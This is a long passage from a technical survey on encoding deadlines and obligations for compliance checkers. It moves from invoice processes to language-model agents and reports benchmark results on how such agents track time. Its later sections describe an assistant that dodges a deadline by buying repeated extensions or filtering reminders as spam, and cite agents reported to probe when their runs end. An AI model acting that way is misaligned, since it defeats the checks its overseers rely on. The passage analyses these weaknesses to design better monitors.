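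An obligation may still be pending when a trace ends. Colombo Tosatto and his co-authors rule this out by assuming that the end task satisfies every deadline condition. If the accounts department's process ended right after filing, the checker would therefore report a violation, even if the real deadline were weeks away. The assumption suits a process that finishes only when the case is closed, but not one that hands the invoice to another department.

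If one run handles several invoices, the same problem arises as in timed state sequences, because "paid" stays true after the first payment. The annotation of "receive" has to reset both "paid" and "closed". If it adds only ¬paid, "closed" is still true from the previous month, so the deadline of the new obligation has already arrived and the checker reports a violation at once. Modelling each invoice as a separate run avoids the problem.

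### Full, partial and compensated compliance

A process is fully compliant with an obligation if every trace fulfils it, and partially compliant if at least one does. The invoice process is partially compliant, because the company can meet the obligation by paying and breach it by filing. Partial compliance only shows that the procedure allows employees to obey the norm, and they might still choose the filing branch every time.

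*Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance* adds compensation, which gives four overlapping degrees:

| Degree | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Full obligation compliance | Every trace fulfils the original obligation. |
| Full compensation compliance | Every trace fulfils the original obligation or compensates for violating it. |
| Partial obligation compliance | At least one trace fulfils the original obligation. |
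| Partial compensation compliance | At least one trace fulfils the original obligation or compensates for violating it. |

A process that meets none of these is not compliant. Suppose the supplier accepts late payment with a fee as compensation. If the company adds a task "pay with fee" after the accounts close, the result depends on where in the diagram it goes:

| Design | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
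| The filing branch continues with "close" and "pay with fee", and the paying branch with "close" only | 2 | full compensation compliance, partial obligation compliance |
| After "close", a second XOR block offers "pay with fee" or "no action" | 4 | partial obligation compliance only |
| The company always closes the accounts first and then pays with the fee | 1 | full compensation compliance, but no trace fulfils the original obligation |

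The design with two XOR blocks does not reach full compensation compliance because in one trace the clerk files the invoice and then takes no action. In practice, a clerk would presumably choose "pay with fee" whenever the invoice was unpaid. But the XOR blocks in these definitions have no conditions, so the checker tests every combination of choices, including those the company's rules exclude. Putting the filing task and "pay with fee" in the same branch removes the false alarm.

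A compensation is already in force in the state where the violation occurs, whereas the original obligation comes into force only after the state that triggers it. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues chose this to handle the "gentle murder" norm, which requires a person who kills to kill gently. A gentle killing violates the obligation not to kill and fulfils the compensation in the same act. The same happens when an accounting program closes the books and pays all overdue invoices with fees in a single task.

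Governatori uses "weakly compliant" in two senses. A trace is weakly compliant if every violation in it is compensated for, while a process is weakly compliant if at least one of its traces is compliant. Regorous counts a process as compliant if each trace fulfils its obligations or compensates for violating them, so a company that always pays late with a fee passes. A supplier who needs the money on time would want the compliance report to distinguish that company from one that never pays late.

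### Thirty days without a clock

The deadline in the worked example is a task. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues make clear that triggers and deadlines in the abstract framework are conditions on states, not times. Such conditions can express "pay before closing the accounts", but not "pay within 30 days".

Traces A and C both have the task sequence "receive, pay", but only the payment in A is on time. A checker that uses only the order of tasks must give both traces the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Trace B contains no payment, so the checker can report a violation at the end of the process, but it cannot date the violation to day 30.

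The modeller can add the passing of day 30 as a task of its own and place it in parallel with the payment:

SEQ(start, receive, AND(pay, day 30 passes), end)

This process is partially compliant because the payment comes before the deadline in one trace and after it in another. The result would be the same whether the company normally pays in two days or in six weeks, because the check shows only that late payment is possible.

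Another approach is to tie the deadline to a task whose date the company controls, such as closing the accounts on the last day of each month. For an invoice that arrives on the first of a 31-day month, the close falls on day 30. For one that arrives on the 20th of a 30-day month, it falls on day 10, and the checker would treat a payment on day 15 as late. The company can adopt the stricter rule as its own policy, but the checker then tests compliance with that policy instead of the contract.

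### What durations add

A timed process model gives each task a minimum and maximum duration. Suppose approval takes 5 to 12 days and payment takes 1 to 3. Some invoices also need a query to the supplier, which takes 10 to 20 days.

| Path | Earliest payment | Latest payment | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, pay | day 6 | day 15 | always |
| query, approve, pay | day 16 | day 35 | not always |

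Durations add up along a sequence, and an AND block takes as long as its slowest branch. The checker can now determine whether the process meets the 30-day norm. The company could repair the process by limiting queries to 15 days, which would move the latest payment to day 30.

If invoices can wait between tasks, the model needs a maximum waiting time as well as time limits on the tasks. For example, an approved invoice may wait a month for someone to start the payment. A loop, such as sending the invoice back for approval, also needs a limit on its repetitions. Without these limits, payment could be delayed indefinitely, so the process cannot be fully compliant.

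Timed automata suit this kind of model, since the clock that measures the 30 days can run alongside clocks that limit how long each task takes. A temporal formula can also compare the two dates directly, with the stored time variables that Mellema and Dignum borrow from Timed Propositional Temporal Logic. If "*t*." stores the present time in *t*, the invoice norm becomes

G *t*.(invoice → F *u*.(pay ∧ *u* ≤ *t* + 30))

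In words, whenever an invoice arrives at time *t*, a payment follows at some time *u* that is at most 30 days later.

The limits are assumptions about how people will behave. A model in which no invoice waits more than five days excludes trace B. A successful check proves that payment is on time provided everyone keeps to the limits, so a monitor still has to detect any invoice that someone forgets.

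### Regorous in a telecommunications company

Governatori reports a test of Regorous on the 2012 Australian code that protects telecommunications customers. The test took place in May and June of that year, before the code took effect in September. The team translated the section on complaints into FCL by hand. That section has about 100 paragraphs, and the code also defines about 120 terms. The translation contained 223 propositions and 176 rules, 33 of which only defined terms. In 7 cases, one rule overrides another.

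The rules contained 90 different achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations, 7 prohibitions and 5 punctual obligations. Only 5 of the achievement obligations end when the company violates them. The other 85 remain in force after a missed deadline, like the duty to pay the overdue invoice, and the whole section contains only two compensations. So under this code, a company that misses a deadline is usually in breach and still has to do what it should have done.

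The industry partner had no written process models, so its staff drew them with the researchers' help. Regorous found several places where existing practice did not comply with the new code. The company already knew about some, but others were new to its business analysts, who accepted them as genuine. The team then revised the processes and designed the new ones the code required, which produced six annotated models. Five were small enough to check in seconds. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and took about 40 seconds to check on a laptop. Its shortest path had 6 tasks and its longest 33, including two loops.

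This is good evidence that the method works at the scale of a real regulation, but weaker evidence about its accuracy, because the paper doesn't report how many problems were found or the rates of false alarms and missed breaches. The published algorithm also moves from task to task without a clock, so a limit such as the two working days for acknowledging an emailed complaint has to be encoded in the annotations or the rules.

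Governatori argues that if software runs every task and follows the model, all instances of a compliant process are compliant, and that this could remove the need for monitoring and audits. He accepts that the company needs other methods where employees decide what to do and when. For the argument to hold for deadlines, the software would also have to keep to the durations in the model, which depend partly on people and systems outside the company.

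### Which features make checking hard

Checking a single trace is easy, but a process can have an enormous number of them. Twenty binary choices in sequence give more than a million traces, and ten parallel tasks can run in 3,628,800 different orders. The method in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance* groups similar traces to avoid examining them individually, although in the worst case each trace needs its own group.

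Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, prove that checking compliance is hard even for structured processes, whose blocks nest properly, and for obligations that have only a trigger, a content and a deadline. Colombo Tosatto, Kelsen and Governatori show that deciding whether a process is partially compliant is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is fully compliant is coNP-complete. A compliant trace proves partial compliance, and a violating trace disproves full compliance. Either kind of trace can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one in polynomial time whenever one exists.

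Checking is difficult partly because obligations interact. Suppose a company must pay its supplier and its landlord before the month ends but has only enough cash to pay one of them. One trace meets the first obligation and another meets the second, but no trace meets both. Finding a compliant trace therefore requires considering all the obligations together.

Deciding whether a process has a compliant trace can be as hard as satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Satisfiability asks whether yes-or-no variables can have values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "*x* or not *y*". Any such problem can be turned into a process with one XOR block per variable, containing a task for "yes" and a task for "no". Each task is annotated with the clauses it makes true, and each clause has an obligation to make it true before the process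 ends. A compliant trace exists exactly when the original problem has a solution.

Full compliance can be much easier to check, because a process fails if even one trace violates one obligation, so the checker can take each obligation separately. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2020) show that this takes polynomial time if the process is structured and has no loops, and if every trigger, content and deadline is a single literal. Their method turns the process into a tree of blocks and searches for a failure pattern, which for the invoice is "invoice, then closed, with no payment between". It evaluates each task, then combines the results block by block up to the whole process, without listing the traces.

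The restriction to literals is essential because a single obligation can encode the whole puzzle if its content can be any formula. Each task sets its variable to true or false, and the last task triggers an obligation that at least one clause be false. The process is then fully compliant exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A modeller can sometimes avoid a complex formula by annotating tasks with a new literal that stands for it, but only if each task affects that literal in the same way in every trace.

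The restriction to structured processes is less limiting. Colombo Tosatto and his co-authors cite a study by Polyvyanyy and colleagues in which 406 of 604 reference models from the software company SAP were structured, and another 19 could be converted. Size is also seldom a problem in practice. In *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues attribute the theoretical difficulty to parallel tasks and exclusive choices, but observe that real models are usually simple enough to check by brute force. They want faster methods for settings with little computing power, such as blockchains.

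### A privacy act in linear temporal logic

Many compliance tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators F ("at some time from now on") and G ("at all times from now on") without the intervals of MTL. Governatori objects to this practice in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. He invents a privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
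- Someone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Collecting personal or medical information under a court order complies with the act. Without an order, someone complies if they collect neither. If they collect only personal information and then destroy it, they are weakly compliant, because the destruction compensates for the violation. If they keep the personal information or collect any medical information, they violate the act.

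Governatori starts from the premise that a prohibition is a maintenance obligation, which suggests writing "*A* is forbidden" as G¬*A*. He then uses the usual definition in deontic logic that an act is permitted if it is not forbidden. The negation of G¬*A* is equivalent to F*A*, so "*A* is permitted" becomes F*A*.

A direct translation of the act on this basis fails at once. A court order makes F*A* true while the general prohibition still requires G¬*A*, which is a contradiction. Governatori therefore builds the exceptions into the conditions, and uses the operator ⊗ for compensation:

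| Formula | What it should express |
|---|---|
| N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*) | Without an order, *A* is forbidden, and *B* compensates for it. |
| N2: *C* → F*A* | With an order, *A* is permitted. |
| N3: G¬*A* → G¬*D* | If *A* is forbidden, so is *D*. |
| N4: F*A* → F*D* | If *A* is permitted, so is *D*. |

Now suppose there is never a court order, and an organisation collects personal and medical information at the same moment, then destroys the personal information at the next moment. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because *A* happens, so its condition G¬*A* is false. N4 is true because both *A* and *D* happen. The trace satisfies all four formulas, so the checker accepts it.

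The act forbids this conduct. The organisation was never permitted to collect personal information, and destroying it later does not make the collection permitted, so it was not permitted to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, who all agreed. He presents this as an informal check, but the legal premise seems secure.

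### Whether the fault lies in the logic

The formulas also wrongly reject compliant behaviour. If the same organisation collects no medical information, it is weakly compliant by Governatori's own classification, yet N4 is false because *A* happens and *D* does not. Under these formulas, an organisation that has illegally collected personal information can become compliant by illegally collecting medical information as well. N2 is just as odd, since it rejects any trace in which a court authorises a collection that nobody carries out.

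Both errors come from reading F*A* as permission. In deontic logic, "not forbidden" means that *A* occurs in at least one acceptable alternative to what actually happens. An LTL formula describes only the actual trace, so ¬G¬*A* means that *A* will occur. Negating G¬*A* does give F*A*, but G¬*A* means that *A* will never occur, not that it is forbidden.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, make this reply, because others had begun to cite Governatori's paper as a reason not to use temporal logic for norms at all. They describe the three kinds of trace in ordinary LTL:

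| Kind of trace | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F*B*) ∧ G(¬*C* → ¬*D*) |
| Violating | F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F*B*))) |

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The disputed trace is violating because *D* happens without an order. Without the medical information, the trace is weakly compliant, and an unused court order causes no violation. So LTL can classify the traces correctly, and the example does not show that LTL cannot express the act.

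Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one formalisation and that using F for permission is open to objection. But he argues that if people first work out which traces are legal and then write formulas to match, they have already done the legal reasoning for which the formalisation was intended. He adds that a formalism without permissions cannot represent most real laws.

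The reply by Alechina and colleagues is open to this criticism. Their formulas never mention permission. They replace "unless permitted to collect personal information" with "unless there is a court order", which is correct only because this act gives no other ground for permission. If parliament added consent as another ground, someone would have to revise every formula that contains *C*.

A modeller can avoid this by treating permission as a proposition, much as the violation constant treats violation. Let *perm* mean that the organisation may collect personal information:

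G(*perm* ↔ *C*)

G((*A* ∧ ¬*perm*) → F*B*)

G(*D* → *perm*)

These formulas follow the act section by section. They reject the disputed trace and accept it once the medical information is removed. Adding consent changes only the right-hand side of the first formula. Governatori's two options, using F or having no permissions at all, are therefore not the only ones. However, LTL has no logic of permission, so the modeller has to write down every connection between what is permitted and what is forbidden. In FCL, exceptions and compensations are part of the language.

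Governatori himself also suggests that time is not the cause, noting that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, which has no temporal operators. A state with a compensated violation still counts as more or less legal, so if "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the violation itself becomes permitted. He conjectures that any logic with this definition of permission has a similar problem.

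Governatori has nevertheless drawn broader conclusions elsewhere. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) criticise compliance frameworks that use temporal logic, giving an example based on real norms where LTL conflicts with the legal understanding. In the abstract of a later talk, Governatori argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or gives legally wrong results. The privacy act example supports this claim for encodings that use F for permission, but not for G(invoice → F[0,30] pay), where F marks the time allowed for payment and no permission is involved.

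The act also sets no time limit for destroying the information, and neither does F*B*. No finite record can therefore prove a violation, as with the seller who owes a receipt but has no deadline. Alechina and colleagues mention in a footnote that a real law would set a limit. They also suggest replacing *B* with the condition that nobody reads the data until the organisation destroys it. A finite record could then prove a breach if someone read the data before it was destroyed, but proving a breach by an organisation that neither reads nor destroys the data would still require a deadline.

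There is little evidence so far on whether temporal formulas remain manageable for a whole statute. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) reports that researchers have handled temporal-logic policies with more than 1,000 binary operators, and that extracting these from engineers' informal descriptions took very careful work. The paper found no study of legal provisions on that scale, only formalisations of smaller portions of privacy laws, often with interpretations made for one application.

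## Where the encodings fail for open-ended agents

A compliance checker can examine a company's invoice process in advance because its diagram lists every task, the task's effects and the possible orders of tasks. Nobody can list in advance the possible actions, tasks and running time of an open-ended agent, such as a language-model assistant with a web browser and an email account. The assistant can cancel a contract through a form or by email, or pass the work to another program, and it computes only when something calls it. Dastani and colleagues observe that developers often have to check even ordinary software at run time, because its code is unavailable or checking it in advance would take too much computation. An open-ended agent also has no complete set of traces to check.

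Suppose a company's software subscription renews for a year at the end of day 30 unless the supplier has received notice of cancellation by then. On day 0, an employee tells an assistant to send the notice in time. On day 3, the assistant passes the task to a second agent and ends its session. The second agent drafts the notice, asks for the account number, gets no reply and stops. Neither agent is running when day 30 ends, and the subscription renews.

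If ρ is "notice received" and δ is the end of day 30, O(ρ ≤ δ) puts a violation at the end of day 30, as it does for the unpaid invoice in trace B. That verdict is correct, but small changes to the story produce wrong or useless ones, because the encodings rely on six assumptions that a process model can guarantee and this assistant does not.

### Every way of performing is in the vocabulary

In the event calculus, an obligation ends when an event the modeller has listed, here send(notice), occurs. MTL formulas and process annotations also specify in advance what counts as performance. Suppose the second agent switches off automatic renewal on the account page instead of writing to the supplier. The subscription will end on day 30, but the record contains no send(notice), so under the closed-world assumption the obligation counts as violated. Conversely, an email to an address the supplier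 never reads counts as send(notice), though it may not be valid notice under the contract.

The known repair is a rule by which one act counts as another. King builds his framework on these counts-as rules, which he takes from the philosopher John Searle. Each rule gives one thing the status of another within a particular context, so that a printed note bearing the right EU symbols is money inside the EU. For subscription *s*, such a rule could be

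Happens(notice(*s*), *t*) ← Happens(switchOff(*s*), *t*) ∧ HoldsAt(acceptsOnline(*s*), *t*)

The norm then refers only to notice(*s*), and further rules cover emails and letters. If the supplier stops accepting online cancellations, the fluent acceptsOnline(*s*) becomes false, but the norm does not change.

Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018) make a similar separation in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, where a separate statement assigns each particular act to a type of action. They also warn that if a program searches the whole record for a match, an old act, such as last year's cancellation notice, may discharge a new obligation.

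Akinkunmi and Babalola also object that actions in the event calculus take no time. Cancelling by chat may begin on day 30 and finish on day 31. A modeller can record the start and the finish as two events, but must then specify in the counts-as rule which one is the notice.

The list of counts-as rules is never finished. Each new way to cancel a subscription leads to false violations until someone writes a rule for it. King's framework can compute the smallest changes to a set of counts-as rules that would make an institution comply with higher-level rules, as when a national law must comply with a human-rights charter. But this corrects the institution's design and does not discover cancellation methods that nobody has described.

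A modeller can avoid most of the list by stating the obligation's content as a result, such as "the supplier's records show that the subscription will not renew", which any successful method makes true. The monitor then needs access to those records and has to trust a supplier that profits from the renewal.

### The agent cannot move the trigger or the deadline

The operator O(ρ ≤ δ) treats δ as something that happens whatever the agent does. Suppose δ is "the subscription renews for a year", and the supplier offers one-month extensions at full price. An assistant can prevent δ from ever occurring by accepting an extension whenever renewal approaches. The obligation is then never violated, even though the company keeps paying.

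Triggers have the same weakness. If the norm is to cancel within ten days of receiving the supplier's reminder, an assistant that filters the supplier's emails as spam may never detach the obligation. This can happen unintentionally if the assistant is following a general instruction to reduce unwanted email.

Mellema and Dignum's operator requires the deadline δ to occur in every future, so an agent that can prevent δ has no obligation to meet it.

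One repair is to calculate the due date when the obligation arises and store it. Later extensions then make no difference, and the violation occurs at the end of day 30, but the stored date is wrong if the supplier validly moves the renewal to day 20. Another repair is a separate norm that forbids the assistant to change the renewal date or block reminders without permission. This is a maintenance obligation, so the first forbidden change proves a breach, but the modeller has to list the forbidden changes. A monitor could instead compare the renewal date with the stored one each day. That detects any change without a list, though someone still has to find out who made it. The monitor can take its report of the trigger from the mail server, which the assistant doesn't control.

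These failures follow from the definitions. To test for them, an experiment would have to give an agent both a deadline and some means of moving it. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over simulated weeks of recorded news, market data and social-media posts, but the agents' actions could not change the recorded world. The nearest evidence is a public investigation, cited in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), of agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The summary in *AgentTime* therefore describes an attempt to learn a deadline, but it does not mention any attempt to postpone one.

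### The agent could have acted

Most of the encodings derive a violation when ρ is absent, whether or not the agent could have achieved it. Giannikis and Daskalopulu's contract rules are an exception, with separate repairs for debtors who lacked the ability or the power to perform. If the supplier's only cancellation channel is out of order for the whole month, O(ρ ≤ δ) gives the same violation as before. This may suit the contract, since the company must pay for the renewal either way, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the assistant was at fault or needs to be changed.

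Stit logic can represent the difference. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the possible futures, called histories, into groups. In deliberative stit, a version that John Horty and Nuel Belnap studied, [*a*]φ means that agent *a* sees to it that φ. It is true on a history if two conditions hold:

- φ is true on every history in the group that *a* chooses there.
- φ is false on at least one history through the same moment.

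The second condition excludes whatever was going to happen anyway. With ◇ for "on some history through this moment", ◇[*a*]φ means that *a* is able to see to it that φ. Refraining is seeing to it that one does not see to it, and it is equivalent to not acting while being able to act:

[*a*]¬[*a*]φ ↔ ¬[*a*]φ ∧ ◇[*a*]φ

The truth of [*a*]φ depends only on *a*'s choice, so [*a*]φ has the same truth value on every history in the chosen group. The first condition for refraining then reduces to [*a*]φ being false now, and the second to [*a*]φ being true under some other choice.

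Applied day by day, this test acquits the idle assistant:

| Days | Able to send the notice? | Refrains? | Time left afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, session open | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 to 30, session ended | no | no | until the end of day 30 |

The assistant was allowed to wait for as long as it was able to act, and by the time waiting was no longer safe, it could not act, so its failure to act did not count as refraining. If waiting on any earlier day counted as refraining, an assistant that waits until day 20 and then sends the notice would also be in violation.

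The assistant's fault was to end the session without arranging to check on the second agent. To capture this, the modeller has to consider plans that extend over time. In alternating-time temporal logic, the formula ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩(¬δ U ρ) means that *a* has a strategy that achieves ρ no later than δ whatever the other agents do. The assistant had such a strategy on day 0 because it could have sent the notice itself, so the failure is attributable to it. If the only channel had been out of order all month, it would have had no such strategy.

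This repair requires a model of every agent's choices, which an open-ended agent lacks. The basic logic also doesn't represent what agents know. If cancellation works only after the user changes an obscure account setting, a successful strategy exists, but the assistant may have no way to find it.

Delegation causes a further difficulty. Stit logics usually assume that different agents' choices at a moment are independent, so that every combination is possible. Under that assumption, [*a*][*b*]φ is never true for two different agents. If it were, [*b*]φ would be true on every history in *a*'s chosen group. That group overlaps every choice open to *b*, so every choice of *b* would guarantee φ. φ would then be true on all histories, which contradicts the second condition for [*b*]φ. So the assistant cannot see to it, at a single moment, that the second agent sees to the notice.

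This result does not cover an instruction on day 3 that leads to a notice on day 10, because the choices come at different moments. A modeller can represent this case with a second norm that requires the second agent to send the notice by day 20. If that agent fails, the assistant has ten days left to send the notice itself, provided something activates it on day 20.

Benchmark designers have dealt with ability in simpler ways. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) test whether language-model agents carry out deferred tasks during a simulated week. They accepted the week only if a policy that consulted every necessary source of information and chose every action when it was due could complete on time every task that was not cancelled. Any missed task was therefore possible to perform, at least for an agent that checked everything. Jin and colleagues give each agent a spending limit and stop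 the run when the money is gone. Their score does not distinguish duties that fall due after the run stops from duties that a running agent neglects.

### The agent is running and can tell the time

Dignum and Kuiper assume an agent that constantly monitors its agenda. A language model computes only when a person or a program calls it, so nothing evaluates the assistant's obligation after day 3. The encodings still correctly derive the violation on day 30, but the obligation can no longer guide the assistant. The assumption of constant monitoring has the most experimental evidence against it.

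#### Reading and tracking the time

Once activated, agents can usually work out the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which five models each answered 70 questions about explicit dates, such as whether a date had passed. Four models answered at least 69 correctly. The fifth answered 57 correctly, including only one of the 14 about past dates. In the main experiment, a user resumed a conversation after a pause without mentioning the date, and the agents called a clock in 157 of 168 replies. The assistant in the example would probably check the date if the employee wrote to it about the subscription on day 29, but nobody does.

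Keeping track of time during a task is harder. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The agents had no clock, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was given only the total time, it reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also gave the time left, it reached 97. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so it could negotiate under a limit it could count.

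Only five of the ten model configurations showed a statistically significant improvement when they knew the time left. Telling the agents to estimate elapsed time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7% but lowered GPT-5-mini from 16.3% to 14.3%. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a related gap in an older model, Llama-3, which in one experiment mentioned urgency in 64% of its reasoning but connected the length of its output with the time used in only 2%.

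A clock helps only if the agent checks it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents 222 tasks, each with a stated time to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that finishes early fails this test but would meet a deadline, so these figures don't measure missed deadlines. Telling agents to work for the full period may also encourage overruns.

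#### Waking up in time

The closest test of the running example is a task in ReLiveGym that simulates 14 days of looking after a trading account. The agent has two hours to place a protective order after each of 29 trades, and four hours to give a funding instruction after each of two demands for more collateral. The scoring program checks each of the 31 duties once, at its deadline.

Jin and colleagues compared three ways of waking the agent. It could choose how long to sleep, write a program that watched for events and called it back, or rely on a schedule that the researchers set and that it could add to but not remove. The table gives the average percentage of duties performed on time:

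| Model | Chooses its own sleep | Writes a watching program | Fixed schedule plus its own additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 90.0 | 65.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 76.2 | 49.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 71.4 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 65.8 | 21.7 | 54.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 39.6 | 77.4 | 85.1 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 28.6 | 32.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

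Jin and colleagues report that the schedule beat self-chosen sleep on this task (*p* = 0.023). The averages support this less clearly, since four of the eight models did better when they chose their own sleep. Each average comes from three to six runs, and results for the same model and method sometimes differed by tens of percentage points. The models were also relatively cheap, because a single run over simulated weeks with a stronger model could cost more than $20.

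The individual failures resemble the idle assistant more closely than the averages do. In another task, the agent had to deliver a digest of popular posts every day. One Claude-Haiku-4.5 agent did this for a week, slept for three weeks, then tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. The simulated clock advances only while an agent waits, so slow thinking could not make an agent late.

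#### Remembering to check

An agent that is running may still be busy with something else. Liu and Gabriel's simulated week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00. At each step the agent must continue an everyday activity, and it sees the time only if it checks the clock. Across eight models, agents were on time for 45% to 68% of the tasks that required a clock check, depending on the set-up. For tasks that required checking another source, such as email or a delivery status, the on-time rate was at most 17% in any set-up.

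This seems to conflict with the 157 clock calls in 168 replies. The difference is probably that a returning user's request makes the date relevant, whereas nothing in the simulated week prompts the agent to check it. The idle assistant is closer to the second case. The two studies also used different models, and Liu and Gabriel's included several small ones. Their abstract credits a GPT-5.4 agent with the best overall score, 65.1%, but in their results this is the average over all eight models in the best set-up. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1%.

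Prompting agents every 30 minutes raised on-time performance of clock tasks to 60%, but across the eight models, agents took 489 actions that were not due, compared with 199 without reminders. A coordinator with three specialist agents performed only 10.7% of the tasks it had to remember from an earlier day, compared with 44.6% for a single agent.

#### Timers outside the model

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing pending intentions and deciding separately when to act on each. The store preserves the cancellation task, but something still has to run the decision on day 30. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system whose agent can create its own reminders and recurring jobs. By default, the system allows 20 automatic work cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour, and skips jobs after reaching either limit. A reminder set for the last hour of day 30 could therefore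 fail because other work had already used up that hour's allowance.

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) moves scheduling out of the agent. In the deployment it describes, an operating-system timer starts a supervisor program, which assigns work to each agent and restarts agents that crash or stall. According to the paper, this ended failures in which agents silently stopped or lost context. This evidence is self-reported and comes from one deployment, without a controlled comparison. The supervisor also needs a record of the deadline, so an assistant that receives an instruction in conversation has to register the date before its session ends.

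### Nobody changes the obligation in the meantime

An MTL formula is fixed before the trace begins. Suppose the employee decides on day 10 to keep the software and tells the assistant, but the second agent still has the original instruction and sends the notice on day 20. The formula for the original norm is satisfied, although the company loses software it wanted. If neither agent sends the notice, the formula is violated, although the duty no longer exists.

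The modeller can add an event that ends a single obligation, as Chesani and colleagues do when a creditor releases a debtor. Changes to the norm itself need more structure. Akinkunmi and Babalola give every norm an identity, so that a program can store the dates of its enactment and repeal. In their account, a norm can be violated only while it is in force.

That rule gives a doubtful result for the invoice. If the supplier replaces its 30-day terms with 14-day terms on day 20, the old norm is no longer in force on day 30, so a customer who has not paid an invoice from day 0 does not violate it. Under most contracts, the old debt would still be due. The test should be whether the norm was in force when it created the obligation, and separate rules should govern changes that affect existing obligations, such as the employee's waiver.

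Someone also has to decide who can make such changes. King uses counts-as rules that modify other rules, so that a government's vote for a change counts as enacting it. Similarly, a message from the employee who gave the instruction could count as a waiver, while an email from the supplier advising the assistant not to cancel would not. King points out that a rule change can alter the conditions for other changes. Suppose that on day 10 the company decides that only its finance department may waive a cancellation, and the employee waives it the same day. Whether the obligation survives depends on which happened first. The monitor therefore has to keep every version of the rules with its dates, and a backdated change can overturn a verdict the monitor has already reported.

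Experiments confirm that agents often fail to act on changed instructions. PM-Bench contains two cancellations, three changes to what a task requires or when to do it, and six reschedulings. No set-up performed more than 47.2% of the changed tasks on time. In one run, a task had been moved to 11:00, when a routine medication was also due. The Qwen3-32B agent checked the clock and took only the medication. The published percentages match nine tasks for each of eight models, so they appear to cover the tasks that stayed in force after a change. They provide little evidence about whether agents still perform cancelled tasks.

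### The deadline is exact

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's triple (*c*, φ, *ttf*) needs a number for *ttf*, and an encoding that stores a due date needs a specific date. If the employee tells the assistant to cancel "without undue delay", the instruction provides neither. Leaving out the number gives "the assistant cancels at some time", which no finite record can show to be false.

The simplest repair is to choose a number, such as three days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation combines a number with a vague phrase, requiring organisations to report certain data breaches to the regulator "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours. The number lets a monitor derive a violation, but an assistant that could have cancelled in a minute still passes the check if it waits until the third day, even if it had no reason to wait.

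Two time limits express the vagueness better. The supplier and the company might agree that a notice within one day is never late and a notice after ten days always is. Between those limits, the monitor reports "undecided" and refers the case to a person. Because of the later limit, a finite record can still prove a breach. However, people must do the work of deciding the middle cases, and an agent that plans its own schedule cannot tell whether a notice on those days would be late.

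The modeller could also tie the deadline to circumstances, for example with the obligations to act as soon as possible in Dignum and Kuiper's logic. Applying such an obligation to the assistant requires a model of when the assistant can act. An agent with many tasks can nearly always act on the required task by postponing another, so the modeller also has to decide which tasks justify a delay.

Some ReLiveGym tasks reduce credit gradually for lateness instead of recording a breach. In one, an agent reports when a disputed question has been settled, and the credit for a correct report falls by a factor of *e* for every 48 hours of delay. A report two days late earns about 37% of full credit, and one four days late about 14%. This works for comparing agents, but a supplier or court that has to decide whether notice was late would still need a cut-off. Someone also has to justify the rate at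 which the credit falls.

The problem of judging a vague deadline follows from the definitions, but there is some evidence of how vague wording affects agents. In another condition, Sehgal and colleagues reminded the agent at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached more deals with this reminder than with the exact countdown. The limit was still exact, so the experiment does not show how a monitor should judge an undue delay.
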